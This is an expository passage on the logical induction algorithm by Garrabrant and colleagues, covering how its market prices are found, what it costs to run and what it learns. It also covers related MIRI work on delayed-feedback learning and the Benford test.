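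Now suppose trader k exploits the market and never loses as much as b dollars. Its copy with budget b makes the same trades, so that copy's net worth also grows without limit. TradingFirm's net worth is at least 2^(−k−b) times the copy's, minus the 2 dollars that the other copies might lose. Because that fraction is fixed, TradingFirm's net worth also grows without limit, so it exploits the market too. The algorithm therefore only has to stop this one combined trader.

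### Finding prices

A subroutine called MarketMaker takes TradingFirm's order for day n and finds prices at which the order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The case of a single sentence shows why such a price exists. If the trader would sell or do nothing at a price of 0, set the price to 0. The trader then receives nothing for any shares it sells, so it can't gain. If it would buy or do nothing at a price of 1 dollar, set the price to 1 dollar. It then pays the most that a share could be worth for any shares it buys, so again it can't gain. Otherwise it buys at 0 and sells at 1 dollar. Because its order changes continuously with the price, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

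With many sentences, a change in one price can affect the orders for all the others, so we can't treat them separately. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to any continuous function that takes each point of a cube (of any finite dimension) to a point of the same cube. The theorem guarantees that the function leaves some point where it is. A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube, because each price is between 0 and 1. The function they use is:

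new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ ordered at the old prices,

where results above 1 become 1 and results below 0 become 0. Adding shares to prices makes little economic sense, but it works. At a fixed point, no price changes. If the trader is buying φ there, its price must already be 1, because otherwise it would rise. If the trader is selling φ, its price must be 0. All other orders are zero. The trader therefore can't make a profit in any world.

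Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a way to find the fixed point, and repeating the adjustment may not lead there. Suppose the order at price p is for 10 × (0.7 − p) shares. The fixed point is 0.7, but starting from a price of 0, the adjustment moves the price to 1, then back to 0, and so on forever.

The fixed point may also be irrational, so a program can't write it out in full. For example, if the order is for 0.5 − p² shares at price p, the trader stops buying only when p is the square root of 1/2. So MarketMaker is allowed to use prices at which the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. At a price of 0.7, the trader buys 0.01 shares and gains 0.3 cents if the sentence is true, which is within the limit through day 8. A price of 0.707 is close enough through day 14. Because the order is continuous, some list of fractions is always close enough, and MarketMaker tries lists one by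 one until it finds one that works.

The allowances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... of a dollar, so TradingFirm's total gain stays below 1 dollar in every world, forever. It therefore never exploits the market, and so neither does any efficiently computable trader. This completes the proof that the algorithm produces a logical inductor. In one line, the procedure for day n is:

Pₙ = MarketMaker(TradingFirm(P₁, ..., Pₙ₋₁), P₁, ..., Pₙ₋₁).

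MarketMaker sets prices only for sentences that appear in the day's combined order. Every other sentence has a price of 0 until some trader bets on it.

The proof also gives a limit on what a single trader can earn. If trader k never loses as much as b dollars, it can make at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars after it joins, because TradingFirm gains less than 1 dollar and the other traders lose at most 2. For trader 10 with a budget of 5 dollars, the limit is 98,304 dollars. The limit is finite, as the criterion requires, but it doubles with each place on the list.

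### A market with two traders

Suppose there are only two traders, A with weight 1/2 and B with weight 1/4, and each has a single budget of 1 dollar. Every day they bet on a new sentence. A orders 0.9 − p shares, as if it thought the sentence 90% likely, and B orders 0.3 − p. The combined order is

1/2 × (0.9 − p) + 1/4 × (0.3 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p,

which is zero at p = 0.7. At this price, A buys 0.2 shares and B sells 0.4. After weighting, A buys 0.1 shares and B sells 0.1, so the orders cancel. The price is closer to A's opinion because A has more weight.

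If the sentence then joins the knowledge base, A gains 6 cents and B loses 12. After weighting, A's gain and B's loss are 3 cents each. If the knowledge base refutes the sentence instead, A loses 14 cents and B gains 28, or 7 cents each after weighting. The combined trader breaks even in both cases.

Now suppose that every sentence is true and joins the knowledge base the next morning. Without budgets, the price would stay at 70 cents forever and A would exploit the market at B's expense. With budgets, B has only 4 cents left after eight days. At 70 cents, B's usual order could lose 12 cents, so Budgeter would cut it to a third. A's order would then be larger than B's, so the price has to rise. The orders cancel again at 80 cents, where A buys 0.1 shares and B sells 0.2. B loses its last 4 cents and drops out.

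| Day | Price | A buys | B sells | A gains | B loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 70 cents | 0.2 shares | 0.4 shares | 6 cents a day | 12 cents a day |
| 9 | 80 cents | 0.1 shares | 0.2 shares | 2 cents | 4 cents |
| 10 onwards | 90 cents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From day 10, the price equals A's estimate, so A stops trading. The price is still too low, since all the sentences are true, but no trader in this market can profit from that. The full algorithm would eventually include a trader that buys at any price below a dollar. It would also include copies of B with larger budgets, which would take longer to drop out but have smaller weights.

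### The cost of one day

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and a rough calculation for day 10 shows why. TradingFirm contains ten traders on that day. Suppose each bets on just one sentence, a different sentence for each trader, and that prices to the nearest cent are precise enough. Each sentence has 101 possible prices, so MarketMaker may have to consider 101^10, or about 10^20, lists of prices. For each list, it checks TradingFirm's gain under all 1,024 combinations of true and false for the ten sentences. A machine that made 10^18 checks a second would need up to about 31 hours.

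Day 11 adds another trader and another sentence, which multiplies the work by 202. The search could then take almost nine months, and on day 12 it could take 146 years. These figures are also too low, because a trader may bet on many sentences at once and the prices have to become more precise. By day 20, the allowance is about a millionth of a dollar.

Some of this waste is easy to avoid. MarketMaker checks every combination of true and false, even inconsistent ones, so we can find the trader's best case by looking at each sentence separately. That replaces 1,024 checks with ten, but the number of price lists still grows by a factor of 101 with each new sentence. Budgeter can't use this shortcut because it must check which combinations are consistent with the knowledge base.

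The order in which the algorithm lists traders causes a further delay. About 10^30 programs are shorter than 100 bits, so if the list runs from the shortest program to the longest, a useful trader whose program is 100 bits long would not join until after day 10^30, and its weight would then be less than 2^(−10^30). Someone who knew which traders were useful could put them first, and the result would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a single figure for the algorithm's running time because, they point out, it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, which their definitions leave open. They chose those definitions to make the theory clear rather than to make the algorithm fast.

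### Weaker traders, faster inductors

A market over PA that no polynomial-time trader can exploit cannot calculate its prices in polynomial time. Suppose one could. For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". A trader could run the market's own program to find the price of χₙ, which would tell it whether χₙ is true. If the price is below 50 cents, the trader buys one share and gains more than 50 cents. Otherwise it sells one share and gains at least 50 cents. The requirement that trades depend continuously on prices doesn't prevent this, because each order is for a fixed number of shares. If the trader waits for the knowledge base to settle each bet before making the next, it never risks more than a dollar, and its gains grow without limit.

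No logical inductor over PA can compute all its prices in polynomial time, because a polynomial-time trader could then run the inductor's program and exploit its prices. The inductor therefore needs more computing time than the traders it has to resist. The criterion has to limit the traders for the same reason. If it allowed every computable trader, some trader could run any given computable market's program and exploit it, so no program could meet the criterion.

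We can also limit traders to less computation. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their framework doesn't depend on polynomial time. If traders had only about n² steps on day n, for example, the result would be a "dumber" inductor with a better running time. Its prices would only have to reflect patterns that such traders could use, so they could meet this weaker criterion without ever reflecting a pattern that takes n³ steps to write out. Polynomial time is convenient for the proofs, partly because a polynomial-time program that calls another one polynomially many times, on inputs of polynomial size, still runs in polynomial time.

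Using weaker traders wouldn't be enough to make the brute-force search practical. A trader limited to n² steps on day n can still mention dozens of sentences on day 10, and the number of price lists to search grows exponentially with the number of sentences. Using a short, fixed list of simple traders would take much less computation, but the market would then be protected only against exploitation by the traders on that list.

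### How long do the prices take to become accurate?

The logical induction criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. If someone replaced the first million days of a logical inductor's prices with random numbers, the altered market would still be a logical inductor. If a trader exploited the altered market, someone could write the altered prices into its program to make a trader that exploits the original, because the profits would change by only a finite amount.

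It would therefore be useful to know how long to wait, that is, to know a day f(φ, ε) after which the price of a theorem φ always stays above 1 − ε. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate such a day for all sentences, whatever algorithm the inductor uses.

Suppose a program could calculate f. We could then find out whether PA proves any given sentence φ by running two searches at the same time:

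1. Go through all the proofs of PA and answer "yes" if one of them proves φ.
2. Go through all whole numbers b and n, and answer "no" if n is greater than f(φ, 1/b) but the price of φ on day n is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually finds a proof, and the second never succeeds because f guarantees that the price is high enough by then. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds. A logical inductor is non-dogmatic, so the price of φ tends to a limit below 1. For a large enough b, the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/b, so the second search succeeds and shows that φ is not a theorem. Together, the two searches would therefore always correctly decide whether φ is a theorem. No program can do this, for the same reason that no program can calculate coherent probabilities over PA.

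No program can calculate even an overestimate of the waiting time for every theorem, because that overestimate would itself serve as f. So for some theorems the wait is longer than 2ⁿ days, where n is the length of the sentence, and the same holds for any other formula a program can evaluate.

The proof doesn't rule out some narrower guarantees. It depends on a single rule for all sentences, including those for which no program can decide whether they are theorems. A program can settle any claim about individual digits of π by calculation, so a rule that covered only those claims would not lead to a contradiction, though the proof doesn't provide one.

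Making the prices converge in fewer days generally requires more computation each day. For example, a program could publish on day n the prices that the algorithm would reach on day n². Its prices would get close to their limits in fewer days, but each day's prices would take far longer to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some such trade-off for all logical inductors, and leave open the problem of measuring it.

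### A working program

The algorithm takes a lot of computation to run, but it is short enough to program. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, a package written to accompany a guide for software engineers, is only about 15 kilobytes of compressed source. It follows the published algorithm closely and puts simplicity ahead of speed.

The main function takes a newly established sentence and a trader, and returns a list of sentences with their prices. The user supplies the traders, so the program doesn't have to wait for useful ones to appear in a list of all possible programs. This makes small examples possible, but the program protects its prices only against exploitation by those traders.

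The example in the package makes two updates. After the first, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0. No coherent predictor could give these prices, because the first sentence implies the second. The second update swaps the two prices. Neither result shows a mistake in the program, since a logical inductor's prices can be this bad on any finite number of days. Monastic Academy gives prices for two sentences after the first update and three after the second, far too few to test whether the algorithm learns to predict anything.

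## Which reliable methods of prediction does it learn to use?

The algorithm's one guarantee, which takes an enormous amount of computation, is that no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices. The prices must therefore eventually reflect a good method of prediction, because otherwise a trader that used the method would make unlimited profits.

A predictor should learn to do at least as well as any fast and reliable method. Suppose a program judges the nth claim in an efficiently computable list true or false, in time polynomial in n, and makes only finitely many mistakes. Then, as n grows, the probability a logical inductor gives the nth claim on day n must approach 1 for claims the program judges true and 0 for those it judges false. The inductor doesn't need to be told about the program or given a proof that it works.

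### Turning a method into a trader

Suppose a fast program writes out a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, ..., and the price of φₙ on day n is 80 cents or less infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time, and each share will be worth a dollar once its theorem joins the knowledge base, but that can take a long time. If φₙ doesn't join until day 2ⁿ, a trader that has bought a share every day at 80 cents holds 991 unsettled shares on day 1,000. All 991 sentences may be false in some world that the knowledge base has not yet ruled out, and in that world the trader is down about 790 dollars. This possible loss keeps growing, so the trader doesn't count as exploiting the market, even though it will eventually profit on every share.

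Garrabrant and colleagues solve this with a trader that never holds more than one unsettled share in total. With thresholds of 80 and 90 cents, it works as follows:

1. It orders nothing at 90 cents or more and a full share at 80 cents or less. In between, the order changes smoothly, so at 85 cents it is for half a share.
2. It multiplies the order by the part of its one-share allowance that is still free. If it already holds 0.6 of an unsettled share, it buys only 0.4 of the usual amount.
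3. It frees the allowance again when it finds that the knowledge base has settled an earlier bet. This check can be slow, so the trader gives it only a limited number of steps each day. It may notice a settlement late, but it never counts an open bet as settled.

This trader can never be down by more than a dollar, and it gains at least 10 cents on each full share it buys. Every theorem eventually reaches the knowledge base, so the allowance always becomes free again. If the price were 80 cents or less on infinitely many days, the trader's purchases would grow without limit, and so would its profits. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the price of φₙ on day n can be that low only finitely often. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below a dollar, so Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1.

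This result is called provability induction. The same argument, with a trader that sells instead of buying, shows that the probabilities of refutable sentences tend to 0. If a method labels some sentences true and others false, the trader buys those labeled true and sells those labeled false. A finite number of wrong labels costs the trader only a finite amount. A method that is right nine times in ten also gives a trader an advantage, but whether the trader can profit without limit depends on how the mistakes are spread.

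### Patterns without a general proof

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a very slow program, prg, that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The theory cannot prove this for all n at once, but it can prove for each particular n that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2. Each of these claims is also quick to write down, so they form an efficiently computable list of theorems, and the inductor's probability for the nth one on day n tends to 1.

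Suppose prg(n) takes so long to run that the knowledge base confirms the nth claim only on day 2ⁿ. It then confirms the 40th claim on about day 1.1 trillion. An inductor that has learned the pattern by day 40 gives that claim a high probability that day. The gap between prediction and confirmation grows with n, and it would grow faster if prg were slower.

The inductor never becomes certain of the general claim that prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2 for every x, because the theory doesn't prove it. But predicting what prg will do on the next input requires only the claim about that input, and the inductor becomes almost certain of that.

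The paper compares this kind of learning to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. In the comparison, Ramanujan supplies claims and Hardy slowly checks them. After enough have held up, Hardy accepts new ones on the strength of Ramanujan's record, even when their proofs are far beyond his reach. The inductor's prices for "Ramanujan's" claims rise for the same reason, since a trader that buys all of them makes money each time a claim is proved, even if no trader can follow the mathematics.

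Checking the nth claim on day n is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If a program can quickly list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ..., it can also quickly list φ₂, φ₄, φ₆, ..., and provability induction applies to that list too. So the inductor eventually keeps up with two claims a day. It also keeps up with a list that reaches the n²th claim on day n, or the (10n³ + 3)th, or any other position that grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

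### Opinions that last, and opinions that come early

Provability induction only constrains the price of φₙ on day n, so it allows a predictor to give φₙ 99% on day n and 5% the next day. A result called persistence of knowledge rules this out. Suppose p₁, p₂, ... is an efficiently computable list of probabilities, and the gap between pₙ and the inductor's limiting probability for φₙ shrinks to zero as n grows. Then the largest gap between pₙ and the price of φₙ on day n or any later day also shrinks to zero. For a list of theorems, every pₙ is 1, so for large n the price of φₙ stays close to a dollar from day n onwards.

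If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60. It would make 20 cents each time, whether or not the sentence was true, without ever holding more than one share. So the price of every sentence converges. A temporary dip in the price of a theorem gives a trader a similar opportunity. On day m, it can search φ₁, ..., φₘ for a sentence that has become too cheap, buy it and wait for the price to recover.

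Both provability induction and persistence require a fast way to write out the right probabilities. For claims about extremely remote digits of π, the final probabilities are 0 and 1 in an order that, as far as anyone knows, no fast program can produce. A result called preemptive learning covers such lists as well. The lower limit of a sequence (lim inf) is the highest level that it eventually stays above, give or take any small margin. For every efficiently computable list of sentences,

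lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf (the highest price of φₙ on day n or any later day).

A matching equation holds for upper limits, with the lowest later price in place of the highest. Suppose each claim φₙ, which says that a certain remote digit is a 7, spends a long time at 10 cents before its price goes to 0 or 1 dollar. The highest later price is then at least 10 cents, so the price on day n cannot repeatedly fall clearly below that. The lowest later price is at most 10 cents, so the price on day n cannot repeatedly rise clearly above that. So Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 10%.

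A trader could otherwise profit from the delay. If φₙ often cost 5 cents on day n but always rose to 10 cents eventually, the trader could buy a share, sell it after the rise and repeat this with other sentences, all without computing the digit. In general, if the inductor will eventually assign a certain probability to every sentence on a list, it must learn to assign that probability to the nth sentence by day n. Preemptive learning doesn't show that the prices will settle at 10%, which is a separate question about base rates.

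### Relations between claims

If prg(n) is almost certainly 0, 1 or 2, the probabilities of the three outputs should add up to 1, though this doesn't determine each one. Suppose the three prices add up to 90 cents. A trader buys one share of each, and in every consistent world exactly one of them pays a dollar, so the trader gains 10 cents without knowing which output is right. If the prices add up to $1.20, it sells one share of each and gains 20 cents. It waits for the knowledge base to settle each set of bets before making the next. This trader can't make unlimited profits against a logical inductor, so the total tends to $1. The same holds for any fixed number of claims of which exactly one is provably true.

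Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more general theorem, affine coherence, which covers mutual exclusion and any other relation that can be written as bounds on a weighted sum of truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). If the sum lies between a and b in every consistent world, then the same weighted sum of prices on day n also lies between a and b, up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. The weights can vary with the day and depend continuously on the prices, but their total size must stay below a fixed bound, and a fast program must be able to generate the relation.

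Suppose that whenever a program called helper reports an error on input n, prg(n) is 0. The price of "prg(n) is 0" should then be at least as high as the price of "helper(n) reports an error". If the first costs 50 cents and the second costs 70, a trader can buy the first, sell the second, and keep the 20-cent difference. If it ever has to pay a dollar on the second, it receives a dollar on the first.

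These results constrain the probabilities without making each one accurate. The paper describes sets of seven claims in which exactly three are true, but it is hard to tell which. The inductor's probabilities for the seven claims will eventually add up to about 3. If the knowledge base then refutes one of the claims, the other six probabilities have to add up to about 3. Each probability may also change because of how its claim relates to claims outside the set.

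### Programs that halt and programs that don't

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Provability induction still lets the inductor predict halting in many cases. If every program on an efficiently computable list stops, PA proves that each one does, so the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth program stopping tends to 1 as n grows. This holds however long the programs run, as long as their code can be written down quickly. The nth program might, for example, count to 2 to the power 2ⁿ before stopping.

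The inductor also learns in a timely manner to assign a probability of halting that tends to 0 on any efficiently computable list of programs that PA can prove will run forever. A predictor that always answered "it stops" would do equally well on the list of halting programs but would fail on this one. Neither result applies to a list that mixes the two kinds of program if no fast method can separate them.

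If a program runs forever but PA cannot prove it, as with the search for a contradiction in PA, the inductor never becomes certain that the program runs forever. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability on day n that the program stops within f(n) steps tends to 0. This is because PA can refute the claim by following the program for f(n) steps, and the claim is short, since it can use the code for f instead of writing out the number f(n).

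The inductor thus ends up putting such programs in what Garrabrant and colleagues call the "don't hold your breath" category. It can't always distinguish them from programs that stop after an extremely long time, but the difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to wait for an answer.

### What inductive coherence already secured

Inductive coherence, one of the two partial solutions that MIRI announced in April 2016, already secured many of these logical patterns. Its definition mentions only sets of three claims of which exactly one is true, but in *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues show how this extends to larger sets. Suppose exactly one of A, B, C and D is true. The probabilities of each of these sets then add up to about 1:

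- A, B, and "C or D"
- C, D, and "neither C nor D"
- "C or D", and "neither C nor D"

Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third shows that the probabilities of A, B, C and D also add up to about 1. Repeating this step gives the same result for any fixed number of claims.

The definition also covers an infinite list of claims of which at most one is true, such as "the program's only output is 1", "the program's only output is 2" and so on. If one of the first n claims is true, then one of the first n + 1 is true, so the probability that one of the first n is true must converge as n grows. Adding the nth claim therefore changes this probability less and less, and the nth claim's own probability on day n tends to 0.

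However, inductive coherence is little help in predicting patterns that are only statistical. Logical inductors satisfy all three conditions of inductive coherence, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction as a much stronger notion.

### Scoring forecasters when the answers come late

The other April paper approaches the problem from machine learning. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) considers a learner that is given the results of small computations and has to predict the results of much larger ones. For example, it might be given the results of a physics simulator running small environments and then have to predict where a ball will end up in a large one. As the computations grow, the answers take longer to arrive. The paper mostly treats the outcomes as random draws, so that each one has a true probability,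 given what the learner has seen, against which to judge its predictions.

The learner has a list of forecasters, which are programs that predict some outcomes and may abstain on others. The usual measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best forecaster. When answers arrive promptly, many learning methods guarantee that the average regret per prediction tends to zero. This guarantee can become impossible when the delays before answers arrive grow without limit, even if the outcomes are simple coin tosses.

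Suppose the learner must predict one fair coin once, a second coin 10 times, a third 100 times and so on, and sees each coin only after making all its predictions about it. A forecaster that always says 50% is the best possible, and its loss, measured by squared error, is 0.25 per prediction. A gambler that always puts 100% on heads loses 0 on heads and 1 on tails. After four coins and 1,111 predictions, the 50% forecaster has lost 277.75. If the fourth coin came up heads, the gambler has lost at most 111, even if it got every earlier coin wrong. If the fourth coin came up tails, the gambler has lost at least 1,000. Which of the two has the lower total loss depends almost entirely on the latest coin, so the lead keeps switching between them.

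If a second gambler always says "tails", then whichever side of a coin the learner favors, the coin has at least an even chance of landing on the other. When it does, one of the gamblers beats the learner by a fixed share of all the predictions so far, so the average regret can't tend to zero. The same thing could happen with deterministic programs. A large simulation might contain many copies of a chaotic subsystem that all turn out the same way, and some forecasters might bet on the outcome.

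*Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) includes a method for a single learner facing unbounded delays. The learner knows how late each answer is and adjusts its learning rate, counting each missing answer at the largest value it could have. This method can't bring average regret to zero in the problem with the coins, because no learner can.

Giving less weight to later predictions can make each coin count about equally, but choosing the weights requires knowing the pattern of repetition in advance. A weight of 1/n on the nth prediction works here. If the kth coin instead came up for prediction 10 to the power 10ᵏ times, each coin would have about ten times the weight of the one before, though a different weighting could correct this.

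The paper solves this by scoring only some of the predictions. To compare two forecasters, the algorithm picks a prediction on which they disagree, waits for the answer, and only then picks another. The gambler can no longer win a thousand points with one lucky toss, because each coin counts at most about once. The gambler loses 0.5 points per test on average, and the steady forecaster loses 0.25. After 100 tests the gambler should be about 25 points behind, with a typical random variation of 5. However, 100 coins require more than 10^99 predictions, so learning is guaranteed only at a very slow rate.

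The algorithm, called EvOp, runs such tests for pairs of forecasters and for different sizes of disagreement. It scores each forecaster by its worst result against any rival, with an allowance that favours forecasters near the top of the list, and then follows the one with the best score. If some forecaster gives the true probabilities on a subsequence of the outcomes, and all the answers there eventually arrive, EvOp's loss on that subsequence becomes as good as that forecaster's. The guarantee requires such a forecaster, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how to match the best one available when all of them are flawed.

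Logical induction relies on the same kind of waiting, since the trader in the argument for provability induction doesn't reuse its allowance until an earlier bet has been settled. But a trader doesn't need the right probability of anything. It might only compare two prices, buying φ and selling "not not φ" when φ is cheaper. The inductor can therefore learn from many traders that each exploit one small defect in the prices, even if none of them is a good forecaster.

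### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers methods that take polynomial time, but the inductor can also learn from slower methods after a delay. Suppose a method needs 2ᵏ steps to evaluate the kth claim. No efficiently computable trader can finish this on day k, but one can by waiting until day 2ᵏ, when the number of steps is no more than the number of the day. If the method is reliable, the prices must come to reflect its result on the kth claim by about day 2ᵏ. This is still useful if the knowledge base would need until day 2 to the power 2ᵏ to settle the claim. For the tenth claim, the prices would reflect the result by about day 1,024, while the knowledge base would need until a day whose number has 309 digits. If the method takes as long as running the computation, the inductor gains nothing from it.

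A method that works only for a while has no guaranteed effect on the prices, because a finite run of successes can earn a trader only a finite profit. That profit can still be large. With a 5-dollar budget, the tenth trader's profit is limited to 98,304 dollars, so it could buy almost a million underpriced shares at a gain of 10 cents each before reaching the limit. If its method stopped working before then, the prices might never have reflected it.

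This takes even longer when answers come slowly. Suppose again that the knowledge base settles the nth claim on day 2ⁿ. If the trader that holds one unsettled share at a time buys a full share whenever it can, starting on day 1, it buys again on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. Its next purchase comes on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues say they designed these traders to make the proofs easy, and that a cleverer one could exploit low prices sooner, for instance by spreading its allowance over many small bets. Even so, learning a pattern "in a timely manner" does not mean learning it by any particular day.

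## What probability suits a fact that nothing predicts?

For some mathematical facts, no known method of prediction is faster than working them out. A standard example is the claim that the Ack(5,5)th digit of π is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Ack(3,3) is 61, but Ack(4,4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A short program could calculate the Ack(5,5)th digit of π, but no machine could finish running it.

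Most people would give a probability of 10% to the claim that the digit is a seven, even though the digit is fixed. One reason is that a bettor who used any other probability could lose money over many such claims. Suppose a tenth of 1,000 claims are true and she can't tell which. If a ticket on each claim pays 1 dollar when the claim is true, the 1,000 tickets will pay about 100 dollars in total. She loses about 50 dollars if she buys them all at 15 cents each or sells them all at 5 cents each. 10 cents is the only price at which she roughly breaks even whether she buys or sells. So the 10% reflects how common sevens are and how little she can calculate.

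It is hard to say exactly when this reasoning applies. In their paper on delayed answers, Garrabrant and colleagues ask what it means to have no relevant information about a digit of π that one knows how to compute. A natural answer is to take the rate at which similar claims are true as the probability, but as MIRI points out, part of the problem is deciding which claims count as similar. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. For example, the claim that the Ack(5,5)th digit of π is a 7 belongs to the class of claims that a particular digit of π is a 7, and about a tenth of those checked so far are true. It also belongs to a list containing it and 99 known theorems, and at least 99% of the claims on that list are true.

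A good reference class should be simple to describe, which rules out the list with the 99 theorems. It should also have no easily recognizable part with a different rate. The class of numbers near 10^100 fails this requirement for predicting primes, because its odd members are prime at twice the overall rate.

### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a test of whether a predictor can find the right rate. The test uses Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many collections of numbers. Under this law, a number starts with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9.

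The powers of 3 provably follow the law. A number starts with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is less than log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. The logarithm of 3ⁿ is n × log₁₀(3). Because log₁₀(3) is irrational, the fractional parts of these logarithms spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of them fall below 0.301.

The test uses only a few of these powers, spaced extremely far apart. The first is 3³, or 27, and the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each one the exponent of the 3 below it. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit. The nth number is written 3↑ⁿ3.

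A program passes the Benford test if the probability it gives to "3↑ⁿ3 starts with a 1" tends to log₁₀(2) as n grows. The program must give each sentence a single probability within a time limit. The limit can be enormous, but the numbers in the test eventually outgrow any limit the paper allows.

A program could pass just by having 0.301 written into its code. The paper therefore defines a generalized test, which requires the program to find the right probability for every sequence of claims that looks like repeated flips of a biased coin.

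### Irreducible patterns

The paper calls such a sequence an irreducible pattern. It consists of infinitely many sentences that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can each prove or refute, and a program must be able to recognize these sentences within the time limit. The pattern has probability p if no other program can quickly select some of the sentences and get a rate of truth that stays far from p. More precisely, there must be a constant c such that, for every selection program of k bits and every m of at least 3, the rate of truth among the first m selected sentences differs from p by less than

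c × k × √(log log m) / √m.

Suppose c is 1 and the program is 100 bits long. The rate can then differ from p by up to 16 percentage points among the first million selected sentences, but by at most 1.7 points among the first 100 million. For longer programs, the rate can differ from p by more, because the program can contain some of the answers. Someone who had worked out which of the first 50 sentences are true could write a program that selects only the true ones, but this would not mean the sequence has a useful pattern.

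The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the results of repeated coin flips stray from their average. In the paper's preprint, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) prove that if coin flips decided the truth of each sentence, the sequence would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. Because infinitely many selection programs each have a chance to break the limit, they group the programs by length, from L bits up to 2L bits, where L is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each group has at most 4^L programs. For a suitable c, each program in the group breaks its limit with probability at most ε^L, so the chance that at least one does is at most (4ε)^L. If ε is 1/400, the groups contribute at most 1%, 0.01%, 0.000001% and so on, for a total of just over 1%. A large enough c makes the total as small as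 desired.

Nobody has proved that the claims in the Benford test are an irreducible pattern. The proof for powers of 3 doesn't carry over, because a small selection of powers, such as only those that start with a 1, can have completely different first digits. The paper has to assume that 30.1% of the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 start with a 1 and that no fast program can pick out a part of the sequence with a different rate. According to the paper, the choice of numbers isn't very important, since any other sequence that grows fast enough and follows Benford's law would also work.

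### Searching for a reference class

The paper's algorithm passes the generalized test by searching for a good reference class. To assign a probability to the Nth sentence, it considers short programs X and Y that both accept the sentence. X represents a possible reference class, and Y represents a part of it that might have a different rate. The algorithm looks at the earlier sentences that both programs accept and that it has had time to settle. If there are Q of these and a fraction F of them are true, it scores a candidate probability P by the larger of two numbers:

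- the length of X in bits
- |F − P| × √Q / (length of Y × √(log log Q))

For each P and Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score. Then, for each P, it takes the highest of these scores over all Y. It returns the P for which that highest score is lowest.

Suppose X is 50 bits long, Y is 20 bits long, and 30% of the settled sentences in both are true. If P is 50%, the second number is only 0.7 when Q is 10,000, so the score is 50 and the error in P adds no penalty. When Q is 100 million, the second number is 59, so the score rises to 59. If P is 30%, the score stays at 50 however large Q becomes.

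If a program Z recognizes an irreducible pattern with probability p, the algorithm's answer tends to p. When X is Z and P is as close as possible to p, the definition of an irreducible pattern keeps the score below some constant C for every Y, so the best score is always below C. When Y is Z, only an X with fewer than C bits can keep the score that low, and there are only finitely many such programs. For each of them, the rate on the sentences it shares with Z must eventually be close to p, so any P that is far from p will eventually score above C.

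The algorithm is far too slow to use. Its running time is about N⁴ times the original time limit, because it tries about N values of P, up to N programs each for X and Y, and up to N earlier sentences. It also isn't designed to obey the laws of probability. The 2015 preprint leaves open whether the algorithm's probabilities for an undecidable sentence, its double negation, its quadruple negation and so on converge.

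An earlier, more direct method was inspired by Solomonoff's work. It picked random programs, favouring short ones, until it found one that had answered every settled question correctly, and then used that program's next answer. Garrabrant's series of posts *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015) gives an example in which this method converges to the wrong probabilities.

The method goes wrong because it judges each program on all its answers together. Suppose A and B are two claims from the Benford test, and C is the claim that A and B are either both true or both false. The method has to answer C before it can work out A or B, so the right probability for C is 0.301² + 0.699², or about 58%. By the time it has to answer B, it has found that A is true, so B and C must have the same answer. Any program that gives them different answers will get one wrong and be ruled out later. The method therefore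 favours programs that repeat their answer to C, and gives B a probability of 58%. If A had been false, it would have given B 42%. The right probability for B is 30% in both cases. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains that learning A should change the probability of C instead, but the method can't revise its earlier answers.

### Tests that use the prices

A logical inductor can revise its answers because it sets new prices every day. To say what its prices should be for claims it can't predict, we need a definition of randomness that accounts for its limited computing time.

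In the standard theory, which Per Martin-Löf founded in the 1960s, a sequence is random if it passes every computable test that a truly random sequence would pass with probability 1. The digits of π fail, because a test can calculate them and check whether the sequence matches. In April 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues did not yet have a satisfactory definition of randomness for reasoners with limited time. Later that year, their paper on logical induction gave one based on the market.

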